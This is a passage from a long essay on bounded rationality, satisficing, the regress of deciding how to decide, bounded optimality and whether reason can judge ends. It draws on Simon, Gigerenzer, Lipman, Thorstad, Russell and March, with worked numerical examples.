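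| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Of the three methods, regression fit known data best but predicted new data worst. This surprised experienced decision theorists, who had guessed that take-the-best would predict 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

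The lead is only three points, and regression is a weak benchmark when it has to estimate many weights from a few dozen items. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a complex Bayesian method predicted better than take-the-best on the same problems, by up to three points on average. Artinger and colleagues cite a study of 63 data sets in which the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the learning sample grew. In one finance comparison, however, the standard method for choosing a portfolio of 25 assets would have needed about 250 years of data to beat dividing the money equally.

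These tests also don't involve uncertainty in Gigerenzer's sense, because the options, the cues and the measure of success were all fixed in advance, and the new items came from the same population as the old ones. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that the bias and variance argument assumes a stable population. The results therefore show that people with little data often can't identify the best rule, which is a weaker claim than saying there is no best rule.

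### Satisficing in two kinds of environment

In their survey, Artinger and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why researchers disagree about satisficing. Under risk, if the agent can see all the options, stopping at "good enough" means giving up something better. If the agent has to search, the optimal policy is often a form of satisficing. In one classic problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the very best one. The optimal policy is to reject the first 37 per cent and then take the first candidate who is better than all of those. With enough practice at search problems, people come close to the optimal stopping rule.

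The survey finds that simple rules often do as well as complex methods, or better, under uncertainty. Online used-car dealers, for example, behave much like Simon's house seller. Nearly all start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. An economic model of the whole market predicted average prices well, but only the simple rule predicted how dealers changed their prices. The rule also explains why two almost identical cars at one dealership can have different prices when one has been there longer. Dealers with more local competition wait less time before each cut, which suggests that they adapt the rule to their market.

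Another rule predicts that customers will buy again if they have bought something within a set number of days. Across 60 data sets, rules of this kind predicted future events better than methods that also used how often the event had happened before. Much of the evidence comes from Gigerenzer and his collaborators, including the survey's authors. However, the researchers who first tested the customer rule had set out to show that a complex model was better. The survey concludes that no class of strategies is generally superior under uncertainty. It also notes that few models specify how people set and adjust their aspiration levels.

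### Fit for what purpose?

Whether a rule fits its environment depends on what its user is trying to achieve. The 37 per cent policy suits an employer who will accept only the best candidate, but one who wants a good candidate on average should start choosing sooner. Critics can therefore object that "fit" presupposes a measure of success, and so a goal, just as expected utility does.

Artinger and colleagues accept that a measure is necessary and say that researchers should judge rules by "their success in achieving a defined criterion", such as profit or accurate predictions. Gigerenzer chose to test predictions instead of preferences because researchers can check whether a prediction is right. A theory that judges rules this way can still do without an optimum, because one can find that a rule scoring 71 per cent beats one scoring 68 without knowing the highest possible score. But the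 criterion comes from outside the theory, so ecological rationality provides no way to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing.

Ecological rationality drops the rational-agent ideal's demand that preferences be consistent. The usual argument for consistency is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. Gigerenzer and two colleagues found more than 100 studies that reported such preferences, but no evidence that anyone had lost money this way. This challenges the usual argument, though a literature search can find only losses that researchers looked for.

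Felin and Koenderink (2022), in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness*, object to the theory's focus on cues, partly because the theory doesn't determine which cues stand out. In the homelessness example, someone had already chosen the cues. Thorstad (2026), in *Ecological rationality without externalism*, addresses the externalism of most versions of the theory, which make people's rationality depend partly on facts outside their minds. Two people with the same evidence and the same rule could then differ in rationality because one was unlucky in their surroundings. Thorstad proposes a version that keeps rationality relative to the environment without being externalist.

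### Common ground with resource rationality

Artinger and colleagues also object that optimizing the amount of thinking leads to an endless regress, since each calculation of how much to think itself takes mental effort. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this by leaving most of the optimization to evolution and learning. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues likewise argue that some inflexible part of the mind must end the regress, and conclude that bounded optimality can only be approximate.

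Bhui and colleagues also describe simple rules as approximations to Bayesian reasoning with extreme starting assumptions. Take-the-best works well for someone who assumes that one cue matters far more than the others, and tallying for someone who assumes that all cues matter about equally. This offers a Bayesian explanation of when each rule succeeds, although people can use the rules without doing any Bayesian calculation.

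In his 2024 essay, Gigerenzer still objects to applying Simon's term to optimization under constraints, but he says ecological rationality is "not truly at war" with logical rationality. He treats ecological rationality as the broader theory, which also has to identify when Bayesian methods work, such as when the world is stable enough for the past to be a reliable guide.

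## Whether these revisions are still maximization

Gigerenzer's objection to calling optimization under constraints "bounded rationality" assumes that Simon's agents were not optimizing, which many economists deny. In their view, a person who settles for a good-enough option is maximizing once the theorist accounts for the time, effort and money that further search would take. Supporters of bounded optimality and resource rationality explicitly ask for an optimum, and critics object that finding it may be as hard as the problem these approaches were meant to avoid.

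### Satisficing as maximizing with search costs

George Stigler made the economists' case in an influential 1961 paper on search, using the purchase of a second-hand car as his example. The buyer should keep visiting dealers until the expected saving from another visit no longer exceeds its cost. Suppose that dealers ask anything from $8,000 to $10,000, with every price equally likely, and that each visit costs $40 in time and petrol. If the latest price is $r$, the next dealer asks less with probability $(r - 8000)/2000$, and the average saving is then $(r - 8000)/2$. The buyer should accept any price up to the one at which the expected saving equals the cost:

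$$\frac{(r - 8000)^2}{4000} = 40$$

This gives $r = 8{,}400$. One dealer in five asks that much or less, so the search takes five visits on average.

To an onlooker, this buyer looks like a satisficer with an aspiration level of $8,400. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) accepted this formal equivalence and noted that he had shown it himself using the example of a house sale. He also conceded that, in the long run, an agent with shifting aspirations might make the same choices as an optimizer who accounts for search costs.

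But this equivalence faces the same objection as resource rationality. For any limit between $8,000 and $10,000, some cost per visit would make that limit optimal. If an economist picks the cost after seeing the limit, the dispute is only about whether to call the buyer a maximizer or a satisficer.

It becomes a dispute about facts when someone measures the cost separately. If the cost of a visit rises from $40 to $90, a maximizer raises the limit to $8,600 before seeing another car. A satisficer has no reason to change it until the search goes badly. A maximizer who knows the range of prices also keeps the same limit after ten disappointing visits, because the eleventh offers the same prospects as the first. A satisficer becomes less demanding, and may go back for a car refused a week earlier. (A maximizer who is still learning about prices might do that too, so a fair test needs buyers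 who know the market.)

### What the agent would have to know

Simon's main answer to the economists was still that agents seldom know the costs and returns of further search. He had met this kind of problem in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935, while studying how the city ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department seemed to agree on the recreation programme's aims, but they kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money between the two until an extra dollar did as much good in one as in the other. They couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play together with adult guidance.

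Milton Friedman replied that only a theory's large-scale predictions matter, which would make this ignorance irrelevant. Simon answered that "we do have microscopes": researchers can watch people decide, second by second if necessary. He also argued that the large-scale evidence did not favour maximization. Economists had confirmed that people generally buy less of a good when its price rises, but Gary Becker, who was no critic of the standard theory, had pointed out in 1962 that many irrational rules have the same result. For example, a household that divides $100 at random between bread and everything else spends $50 on bread on average, which buys 25 loaves at $2 each and about half as many at $4.

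Simon believed that no observed pattern in aggregate data required maximization to explain it, though he admitted that showing this would take a much longer review. He also teased his opponents for insisting that businessmen maximize while they themselves accepted economic theories that were merely good enough.

The economists' redescription works better when an agent lacks information than when it can't work out what its information implies. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, points out that the standard theory can accommodate the cost of gathering information. The statistician Abraham Wald, for instance, worked out how an army should test artillery shells when each test destroys a shell. After every firing, the army decides whether to accept the batch, reject it or fire another. Stigler's buyer has the same kind of problem. But people can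 also be uncertain about what follows from facts they already have. A company's managers may know their industry well and still not know what strategy that knowledge supports. Radner suspected that this uncertainty is at least as important in business as uncertainty about events, and he knew of no generally accepted theory of how to be rational about it.

### Satisficing with nothing left to find

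*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) explains satisficing by this second kind of limit alone. Its agent may know every relevant fact but can combine only a few at a time. In one example, an investor with a $400,000 capital gain would pay $160,000 in total tax over two years by selling now and $155,000 by waiting a year. He knows his income, the gain and the few tax rules that determine these totals, but hardly anyone could tell just by looking at those facts that waiting would save tax.

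One model of satisficing involves a choice between two suits. Each is rated from 1 to 10 for price and for quality, and higher is better for both. The first suit scores 10 for price and 3 for quality, and the second scores 2 and 8. The buyer, Mr. Stitch, values a suit by its total, so the first is better, with 13 points to the second's 10. He knows all four ratings, but he can think about only two at once and cannot store an intermediate result such as a total.

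Since he can't deduce which suit is better, he extrapolates, accepting a conclusion if the facts he has in mind support it strongly enough. The measure of support that Akerlof and colleagues use can be written as

$$\text{fit} = 1 - \frac{\log p}{\log q}$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases consistent with those facts in which the conclusion holds, and $q$ is the same share among all possible cases. For the conclusion that a particular suit is at least as good as the other, $q$ is about 0.53.

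Suppose Mr. Stitch thinks only about the suit with 13 points. The other suit could have any of 100 pairs of ratings, and 72 of them add up to 13 or less, so $p$ is 0.72 and the fit is 0.48. If he requires a fit of 0.8, he is not convinced. A suit with 15 points would also fall short, with a fit of 0.74. A suit with 16 would have a fit of 0.83, and he would buy it without thinking about the other one. Requiring a fit of 0.8 therefore works as an aspiration level of 16 points.

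Mr. Stitch never weighs the cost of another look against its benefit, and he has nothing left to look for. Akerlof and colleagues add that their agent is not a Bayesian optimizer and has no prior probabilities. An economist might reply that counting every case equally amounts to having a prior. Akerlof and colleagues think of fit as a feeling that a conclusion agrees with the facts, which the agent does not calculate. They don't derive the required level of support from anything more basic, though they mention that an agent facing a hard choice might lower it until some conclusion becomes possible. This is very close to Simon's falling aspirations, and it leaves open the same question of whether some other level would serve the agent better.

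The model also predicts a mistake that search costs alone would not explain. If Mr. Stitch compares the suits only on quality, the worse suit's five-point lead gives it a fit of 0.83, and he buys it. If he compares them only on price, he buys the better one. Experimenters could test this by drawing people's attention to one attribute without changing the information or the cost of getting it. So far the model shows that satisficing can arise without a calculation of search costs, which refutes the claim that it must be disguised maximization. It does not show how often people satisfice for this reason.

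### Turning down a better offer

In all these cases, the agent either has not found the better option or cannot recognize it. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that people can rationally decline an option they know is better, even when it has no added drawbacks. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) discusses Slote's example of a homeowner who asks a satisfactory price for her house when she could get more with no additional delay or uncertainty. She explains that a satisfactory price is good enough for her.

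Simon's theory does not support knowingly choosing less than the best available option. In his example, a house seller who receives several offers at once takes the highest, and limited computing power cannot justify taking less when there is nothing left to compute. Slote appealed instead to ordinary contentment. He described an office worker, neither hungry nor full, who would enjoy a free snack from a refrigerator beside the desk but feels fine without one and leaves it there. This seems sensible, and Slote denied that the worker must be dieting or saving room for dinner.

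Philip Pettit, replying to Slote in the same year, asked what reason a seller could give for choosing the lower of two prices. "It is good enough" is equally true of the higher price, so it can't be a reason to prefer the lower one. The seller herself ranks the higher price above the lower, which gives her a reason to take it.

In 2006 Ben Bradley objected to satisficing as a theory of right action, which holds that an act is right if its results are good enough. He argued that every version of the theory permits people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose nine rescued sailors would count as a good enough result, and a lifeboat crew is about to rescue a tenth. A bystander who stops the crew still leaves a good enough result, so the theory permits the interference. Bradley found that adding a condition about personal sacrifice did not solve the problem. The same problem arises for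 the homeowner. If rationality requires only a satisfactory price, it permits her to go to some trouble to talk a generous buyer down to one.

Thorstad suspects that the seller's choice of a lower price seems reasonable only because readers can't fully imagine the case. In real life, a higher price might put buyers off or attract greedy relatives. Without such drawbacks, she is turning down money she could at least give to charity. If she thinks the buyer would put the money to better use, she is no longer failing to maximize value.

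The same reply works for Slote's snack example. If the snack would give the worker nothing that matters to them, the ideal permits them to leave it. A utility function can be flat above a certain point, and someone with such a function maximizes utility by stopping anywhere in the flat range. The example is a real exception to the ideal only if the worker agrees that the snack would make the afternoon better, all things considered, and still has no reason to take it.

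Part of this dispute is therefore verbal, because many contented people count as maximizers once the theorist describes correctly what they want. The substantive question is whether something's being better for a person always gives them a reason to choose it. Observing more house sales will not answer this question. A more helpful case would be one in which the person admits that the extra benefit matters, the philosopher has removed every hidden cost, and declining still seems reasonable. Slote's examples do not clearly meet all three conditions.

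David Schmidtz takes a middle position. He distinguishes doing as well as possible in one part of life from doing as well as possible in life as a whole. Someone looking for a house may settle for an adequate one because work, friends and children need the time. Satisficing about houses can then be part of the best life overall, even if a better house is certainly available. This explains why satisficing often looks wise, but it does not justify satisficing in the case of Slote's homeowner, who could get more money without giving up anything else in her life.

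Schmidtz's position also raises a difficulty that Simon would have recognized. Nobody can calculate how many weekends to spend house-hunting in order to have the best possible life, and trying to work it out takes time too.

### Deciding how to decide

Savage saw this difficulty in 1967. Under expected utility theory, a person betting on a remote digit of pi ought to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

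The obvious remedy is to treat thinking as one more choice with costs and benefits. The economist John Conlisk proposed that an agent facing a problem $P$ should solve a larger problem, $F(P)$, which includes the cost of deliberating about $P$. Das (2006) explains in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that $F(P)$ is also costly to solve. The agent should therefore consider $F(F(P))$, and so on without end. Most research that includes a cost of thinking stops at $F(P)$ and treats it as a good enough approximation.

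This regress of decisions is a problem even if it takes a finite amount of time. If someone thinks about their pension for 60 minutes, spends 6 minutes deciding to do that, and spends a tenth as long at each higher level, the total never exceeds 67 minutes. The agent still has nowhere to start, because every decision is supposed to wait for a higher one. If each level takes as long as the one below, the total time also has no limit.

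Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks why an agent who can't find the best action should be able to find the best way of choosing one. If the second task is also too hard, a model that assumes the agent does it perfectly seems to bring back the rationality it was meant to remove.

In Lipman's example, an agent chooses between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. Arithmetic fixes the answer, but the agent doesn't know it. Lipman therefore treats both answers as possible from the agent's point of view, although one is logically impossible, and treats computing as ruling out impossible cases.

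With some illustrative figures, one can see how each new level changes the problem. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the number is prime. The uncertain prize is then worth $80 on average, so the agent takes the $100. Now add the option of buying a $25 calculator to find out. The agent would collect $200 if the number isn't prime and $100 otherwise, which averages $140, or $115 after paying for the calculator. That is better than $100. But there may be only a 50 per cent chance that the calculator can handle 500 digits, and this cuts the average to $95. The agent should take the $100 after all, unless there is a way to check the calculator first. If reading the manual takes $5 worth of time and settles the matter, reading it first is worth

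$$0.5 \times 115 + 0.5 \times 100 - 5 = 102.50$$

and the best plan is to start with the manual. The agent may also be unsure whether the manual is reliable.

Lipman asks whether a list of options can ever be complete in the sense that every way of resolving a doubt about an option on the list is also on the list. Let $U(O)$ be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options $O$, and let $D$ give the options available for resolving an uncertainty. A complete set is a fixed point:

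$$O = D(U(O))$$

Starting with the actions and adding a level at a time does not always reach such a set, even after infinitely many steps. Lipman proves that the process does reach one if it continues far enough beyond all the finite levels, in a transfinite sequence. The theorist, not the agent, uses this sequence to find the right description of the agent's problem.

Lipman argues that once the description is complete, the theorist has to assume that the agent chooses whatever seems best, because the model already includes any doubt about whether it is best and every way of investigating that doubt. It is therefore consistent to say that a limited agent uses an "optimal" procedure.

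This solves the theorist's problem, but it requires only that the chosen procedure seem best to the agent, whose perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". Lipman defends this by asking what could explain someone choosing one action while seeing another as better. Slote's homeowner would be an awkward case for him. If everyone does what seems best to them, we learn little about their behaviour by calling them maximizers, and the factual claims are about what they perceive. Lipman accepts this and concludes that the way to model limited rationality is to model perceptions.

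Thorstad objects that these towers of decision problems have little to do with the problems that limited agents face. He also cites a less encouraging result by the economist Philippe Mongin, whose version of the regress has a solution only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world, regardless of the evidence.

The political theorist Jon Elster proposed a simpler solution, which is to stop at some level of deliberation, settle for something satisfactory and act. Thorstad agrees that the agent should stop somewhere but doubts that satisficing helps justify stopping. A satisficer needs an order in which to examine the options, an aspiration level and a way of adjusting it, and people can deliberate about all of these too.

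### Leaving the optimization to the designer

Russell and Subramanian stop the regress of reasoning about how long to reason by requiring the best program instead of the best decision. The agent just runs its program. The program may include some reasoning about how long to think, but no further reasoning has to justify it. If that reasoning takes too long, the program scores lower than one that does less of it.

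Das thinks it is more reasonable to ask the designer to do one large optimization than to ask the agent to do a new one at every decision. The cost of the design work can be spread over many uses. If a better program earns one cent more per decision, a million dollars of design work pays for itself after 100 million decisions. The designer also doesn't face the agent's deadline. Even so, Das points out that the burden of being rational has only moved from the agent to the designer.

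Finding the best program for a limited machine may be very hard for its designer. Suppose a machine will face six equally likely situations and has room for only two decision rules. Rule A handles situations 2, 3, 4 and 5, rule B handles 1, 2 and 3, and rule C handles 4, 5 and 6. A designer who picks the most useful rule first will choose A, and adding either B or C will then cover only five situations. The best program uses B and C, which together cover all six.

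Here the designer can check every pair, but with 200 candidate rules and room for 40, there are about $2 \times 10^{42}$ combinations, too many to check. This is the maximum coverage problem, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method always solves it. Russell and Subramanian could find the optimal order for the mail sorter's networks because that problem has a special structure that other design problems may lack.

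Economists met the same obstacle when they tried to design organizations. In the theory of teams, which Radner developed with Jacob Marschak, an organizer chooses what each member observes, whom they tell and how they decide. Even some simple versions of this problem quickly became intractable. After two decades of slow progress, Radner concluded that designing fully consistent decision rules for a real firm is beyond anyone's intellectual ability.

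The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Patricia Rich and others raised the objection against theories of the human mind in 2020. Resource rationality and Gigerenzer's toolbox of simple rules both make thinking tractable by assuming that evolution has already supplied a suitable mind. The group argued that this moves the intractable problem from the individual to evolution without solving it, because if no efficient process can find the best design in general, natural selection can't either.

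Designers also need to know which problems the agent will face. Das imagines an agent, Mary, who makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns after each one whether she was right. Several learning methods would suit her, but none is clearly best across different subjects, even with exact limits on her computing power.

One reply is that a standard can be correct even if nobody can compute what it requires, and that designers can compare two programs without knowing the best one. This reply is good, but a defender of the original ideal can use it too, since that ideal also doesn't require an agent to calculate expected utilities. The only remaining advantage of Russell and Subramanian's standard is that some program on the machine is certain to meet it, which doesn't help anyone find that program.

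Another reply is that evolution or training can come close to the optimum without finding it. Sometimes a method can be proved to come close. In the coverage problem, a designer who repeatedly adds the most useful remaining rule always covers at least 63 per cent as many situations as the best program would. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably higher percentage. Many actual cases are easier than the worst one, and in the six-situation example the same method reached 83 per cent. But evolution and training generally have no such guarantee, and Radner notes that some economists similarly doubt whether competition reliably eliminates firms that fail to optimize.

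How close these processes come is a factual question, and the answer probably varies by kind of program. Mathematicians can settle parts of it by proving which design problems are tractable and which allow good approximations. Experimenters can train programs on tasks with a known optimum and measure how far they fall short. Das recommends using the best known program for the problems an agent can realistically expect. A designer who follows this advice picks the best available program and stops, without any guarantee that it is the best possible. That is closer to how Simon's agents behave than to what Russell and Subramanian's formula requires.

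### Good procedures that lead to bad choices

The title of Thorstad's paper refers to the regress and to a second paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. A traveller wants a hotel room for less than $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, then books a barely acceptable one near the top of her price range. Her sensible method led to a choice that looks irrational. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that it is rational to be irrational when thinking is not worth the effort.

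The traveller's booking is rational by Simon's test of procedural rationality because her method was rational. Thorstad thinks this test obscures important distinctions, and uses a well-known puzzle to show why. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when the answer is 5. Evidence suggests that they sense a risk of error, and it may be reasonable to accept quick answers in general, because checking every one would take too much effort. Thorstad wants to call their checking policy rational, but not their reasoning or their answer. Simon's test rules this out if it counts everything that results from a rational policy as rational.

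Slote's lower standard would also excuse the traveller, because her room is good enough. But people who learn that they have booked the wrong hotel or borrowed too much often want to take the decision back rather than insist that it was satisfactory.

Thorstad resolves the paradox by judging the procedure and the action separately, applying a maximizing standard to each. Suppose the best room is worth 100 to the traveller and the one she booked is worth 80. Comparing every hotel would have taken time and effort worth 30 to her, while satisficing took 5. Satisficing was the better procedure, with a net value of 75 against 70. Booking the room was still the wrong action, because another room was worth 20 more.

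He deals with the regress in the same way. An agent faces several problems, such as what to do, how to decide and perhaps how to choose a method of deciding. Each has its own answer, which can be given without first solving the others. People have real options only at the first few levels, and at the higher ones the best answer may be to do nothing. At the level where people control their own thinking, they seem to rely largely on feelings that an answer is right or wrong, and much less on calculation.

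This works because Thorstad treats maximization as a standard rather than a procedure. This leaves the traveller with a demand at each level that she may have no way of knowing how to meet. Thorstad also disagrees with Russell, who gave up the idea of a rational action for limited agents. The two could agree on every number in the hotel example, so much of their disagreement is about whether to call a booking made by the best available method "irrational".

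Thorstad argues that the question also matters in practice. He describes an overworked mother whose attention is rationally taken up with food, school and bills. She takes out a loan she can't repay, and her family loses its home. He holds that her family can blame her for the loan and that she must therefore have acted irrationally. Some people believe that society owes housing only to those who did not become homeless through their own irrational choices. They will refuse to help her if they judge her by the loan, but will help if they judge her by how she divided her attention. Thorstad thinks that her way of deciding deserves at least as much weight as the loan itself.

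The weakest part of this argument is the inference from blame to irrationality. A person can be responsible for a bad result without having been irrational, and wanting to reverse a decision after more thought may show only that the extra thought was useful. Whether the loan itself was irrational depends on whether a standard for actions may require a conclusion the person could not reasonably have reached in time. Thorstad allows this and Russell does not, and knowing more about the mother's circumstances would not settle their disagreement.

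## Whether limited reason has anything to say about ends

Thorstad and Russell disagree about how to judge the traveller's hotel booking, but neither asks whether she ought to want a good room. This omission reflects instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the view that people can be more or less rational in choosing means to their ends, but the ends themselves can't be more or less rational. The rational-agent ideal doesn't judge what an agent's ends are, but it requires them to form a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes. Limited agents often can't meet this requirement. That doesn't settle whether their limits also give reason some authority over what they should want, and many arguments that seem to support such authority show only that limited agents haven't finished working out their ends.

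### The case that only means are revised

Simon sided with the instrumentalists, at least in his statements of principle. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "wholly instrumental", able to help people reach a destination but not to pick one. Smus, in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, quotes the passage, which ends with the milder claim that reason has "little to say about the ends themselves". Simon also compared reason to a gun for hire that will serve good or bad goals. He argued that because reasoning turns premises into conclusions, nobody can conclude what to do without some premise about what is worth doing, and facts alone don't supply one. This limit comes from logic, so it applies to an infinitely fast reasoner as much as to a slow one.

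Bounded optimality is just as neutral about ends. Russell and Subramanian leave the utility function to the designer, and their theorem about fixed deadlines holds for any choice. Suppose the mail sorter has a six-second deadline and only two networks to choose from. The one-second network misreads 41 per cent of zip codes and the five-second network about 1 per cent. By the theorem, the five-second network is optimal for an honest postmaster, and the one-second network is optimal for a saboteur who wants letters sent to the wrong bins.

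The framework still makes a strict formal demand of the designer, whose utility function must give a number to every possible history of the world. Simon's job applicant, who has separate aspiration levels for salary and commuting time, has no such function to supply. A designer could score any job that meets both levels as 1 and any other as 0, but that would give a job paying $55,000 the same score as the same job paying $90,000, and the applicant doesn't think they are equally good.

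The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is about intelligence, by which he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. People sometimes cite it as evidence that we cannot use reason to judge ends, but someone who thinks reason includes more than these skills can accept the thesis without becoming an instrumentalist. Bostrom mentioned Derek Parfit's example of a person who cares about future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, an attitude Parfit thought irrational. If he was right, the person could still plan superbly, so the example doesn't contradict the thesis.

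### A fixed objective

Russell later came to think that the standard account of artificial intelligence contains a more serious mistake than ignoring the limits on computation. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he objects to building machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people can't write down everything they care about. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

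Bounded optimality does not address which ends an agent should have, because it keeps the utility function of the rational-agent ideal. If the designer leaves something important out of that function, the program that best maximizes it need not protect that thing.

Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. The 1995 notation for bounded optimality could express this by treating people with different preferences as different environments the machine might face. The proposal drops the assumption that anyone can state the machine's end in advance. It still takes people's preferences as the standard, so it revises what the machine knows about its end but does not make choosing an end a matter of reason.

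### Moral reasoning on a budget

Morality looks like a harder case for instrumentalists, since many people think that moral reasoning is about what to aim at. But Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, apply Simon's ideas to moral reasoning and keep the end fixed. In their model, the true moral value of a course of action is the welfare it produces over time:

$$M = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, U(s(t))$$

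Here $s(t)$ is the state of everyone who matters at time $t$, $U$ is the total welfare in that state, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later welfare less weight. A limited agent can't calculate this sum, so it simplifies. It can group people and treat them alike, which reduces what Kanwal and colleagues call breadth. It can also stop tracing consequences after a few steps, which reduces depth. The agent's moral regret is the welfare lost through these shortcuts.

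Suppose a relief agency can send either grain or seed to each of two villages. Grain is worth 10 this year and nothing afterwards. Seed is worth 2 this year, and next year's harvest is worth 15 in the eastern village, where the soil is good, and 3 in the western one. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the possible plans that matter are these:

| Plan | Eastern village | Western village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
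| Grain to both | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Seed to both | 15.5 | 4.7 | 20.2 |
| Seed to the east, grain to the west | 15.5 | 10 | 25.5 |

One official studies each village separately but has time to consider only this year, and recommends grain for both. Another looks two years ahead but treats the villages as one, and recommends seed for both. They disagree completely, although they have the same moral objective, and each recommendation scores more than 5 points below the best plan. Kanwal and colleagues infer that some lasting moral disagreements may come from different shortcuts rather than different values. They define moral progress as getting closer to a fixed objective with the same resources, or gaining the resources to get closer.

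This account fits the two officials well, since they would agree if they had more time. It works less well for a third official who understands the soil perfectly and doesn't care about the western village. Kanwal and colleagues describe breadth partly as a matter of whom an agent treats as morally relevant, so they might say this official has low breadth. But more computing wouldn't change the official's recommendation, because the official rejects the objective.

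Their claim that the model favours no ethical theory is also doubtful. They suggest that rival theories, such as those based on duties and those based on consequences, are efficient shortcuts for different situations, but someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever its consequences isn't trying to approximate a sum of welfare. The discount factor isn't neutral either. At a value of 0.97 a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 5 per cent as much as welfare today, and a philosopher who thinks that future people matter equally would reject this as a mistake about ends. The model assumes that the objective is a discounted sum of welfare and gives no reason to accept it.

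### Preferences that choices help to form

So far we have assumed that the agent, or its designer, has an end from the start. Simon doubted that people always do. His 1955 paper drops the demand for a single ranking and also allows experience to change the pay-offs. He remarked that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

The organization theorist James March centred his criticism of the standard theory on its treatment of ends. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), he observed that a rational choice requires two guesses, one about what will happen and one about what the chooser will want when it does. Research on bounded rationality had concentrated on the first guess. March thought the second needed as much attention, because people often choose things partly to develop new tastes, and sometimes work out what they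 wanted only by looking back at what they did.

Suppose someone with no interest in music is considering a year of cello lessons. They think there is a 40 per cent chance that they will come to love playing and would then rate the year at 100. Otherwise they will regret it and rate it at −20. Skipping the lessons rates 0. Averaging over the tastes they might acquire gives

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times (-20) = 28$$

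so they should take the lessons. But by their present tastes, a year of practising scales is worth −20 however it turns out, and they should stay at home. A maximizer can handle the second guess as one more uncertainty, but has to decide first whose utilities go into the sum. The figure of 100 also assumes a scale on which the present person and the future musician can compare their satisfactions. Expected utility theory takes the utility function as given, so it doesn't settle either matter.

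A formal model of changing preferences shows what can stay fixed while tastes change. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, suppose that a person compares options by those of their properties that motivate the person at the time. If $P(x)$ is the set of properties that option $x$ has and $M$ is the set of motivating ones, then

$$x \succsim_M y \iff P(x) \cap M \ \geq\ P(y) \cap M$$

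where $\succsim_M$ means "is at least as good as, for someone moved by $M$", and $\geq$ is an unchanging ranking of bundles of properties. A graduate who notices only pay will prefer a bank to a school. If a term of volunteering makes usefulness to others start to matter as well, and the unchanging ranking places usefulness above pay, the graduate will prefer the school. The formula describes the change of mind, but it doesn't make either set of motivating properties the rational one to have.

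March also questioned a more general assumption, that people start with goals and then choose actions to suit them. *The Technology of Foolishness*, a teaching handout on his ideas, lists this "preexistence of purpose" as the first of three articles of faith that he found in modern society. March pointed out that nobody treats children this way. Parents encourage children to try things they don't yet want to do, because that is how children develop interests. He proposed that adults should sometimes do the same, treating their goals as hypotheses and acting playfully for a while without demanding a reason. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) concludes that he considered both careful procedure and "sensible foolishness" necessary, since goals are unstable and inconsistent.

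This is good advice for someone whose wants are unsettled, but it doesn't seem to be a case of reason judging ends. The potential cellist has incomplete preferences, and experience may complete them without showing that loving music is more rational than being indifferent to it. March was also cautious about how much formal methods could help. His essay, reprinted in 1988, opens with a student asking him whether decision theory might make people's decisions worse. March answered that the case for it rested on theorems about correctly specified problems and on clients' willingness to pay for advice, not on direct evidence that people choose better with it. A problem is correctly specified only if the client already knows what they want.

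### Designing without final goals

Simon reached a similar position when writing about city planning. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, his book on design, he defended what he called designing without final goals. He compared the process to painting in oils, where each patch of colour gives the painter an idea of what to try next. His main example was the rebuilding of central Pittsburgh, where the first new buildings showed residents what was possible and led them to want further changes that nobody had originally planned. Simon thought that architects who argued about the quality of those buildings had largely missed this point.

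Simon thought that what planners call final goals are really criteria for choosing the conditions they leave to their successors. He recommended leaving future decision makers as many options as possible, along with more knowledge and a greater capacity for experience.

An instrumentalist can accept almost all of this. Suppose a council expects the next generation to want either a park or a railway station on a vacant site, with equal probability. Either one will be worth 100 to them if they want it and 20 if they want the other. Building now is therefore worth 60 on average. Waiting until their preference is known yields 100, minus 10 for the lost use of the site, for a net value of 90. Keeping the site empty is thus a better means of giving later residents what they want. But the calculation doesn't show that the council should care about later residents, and a council that didn't would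 have no reason to wait.

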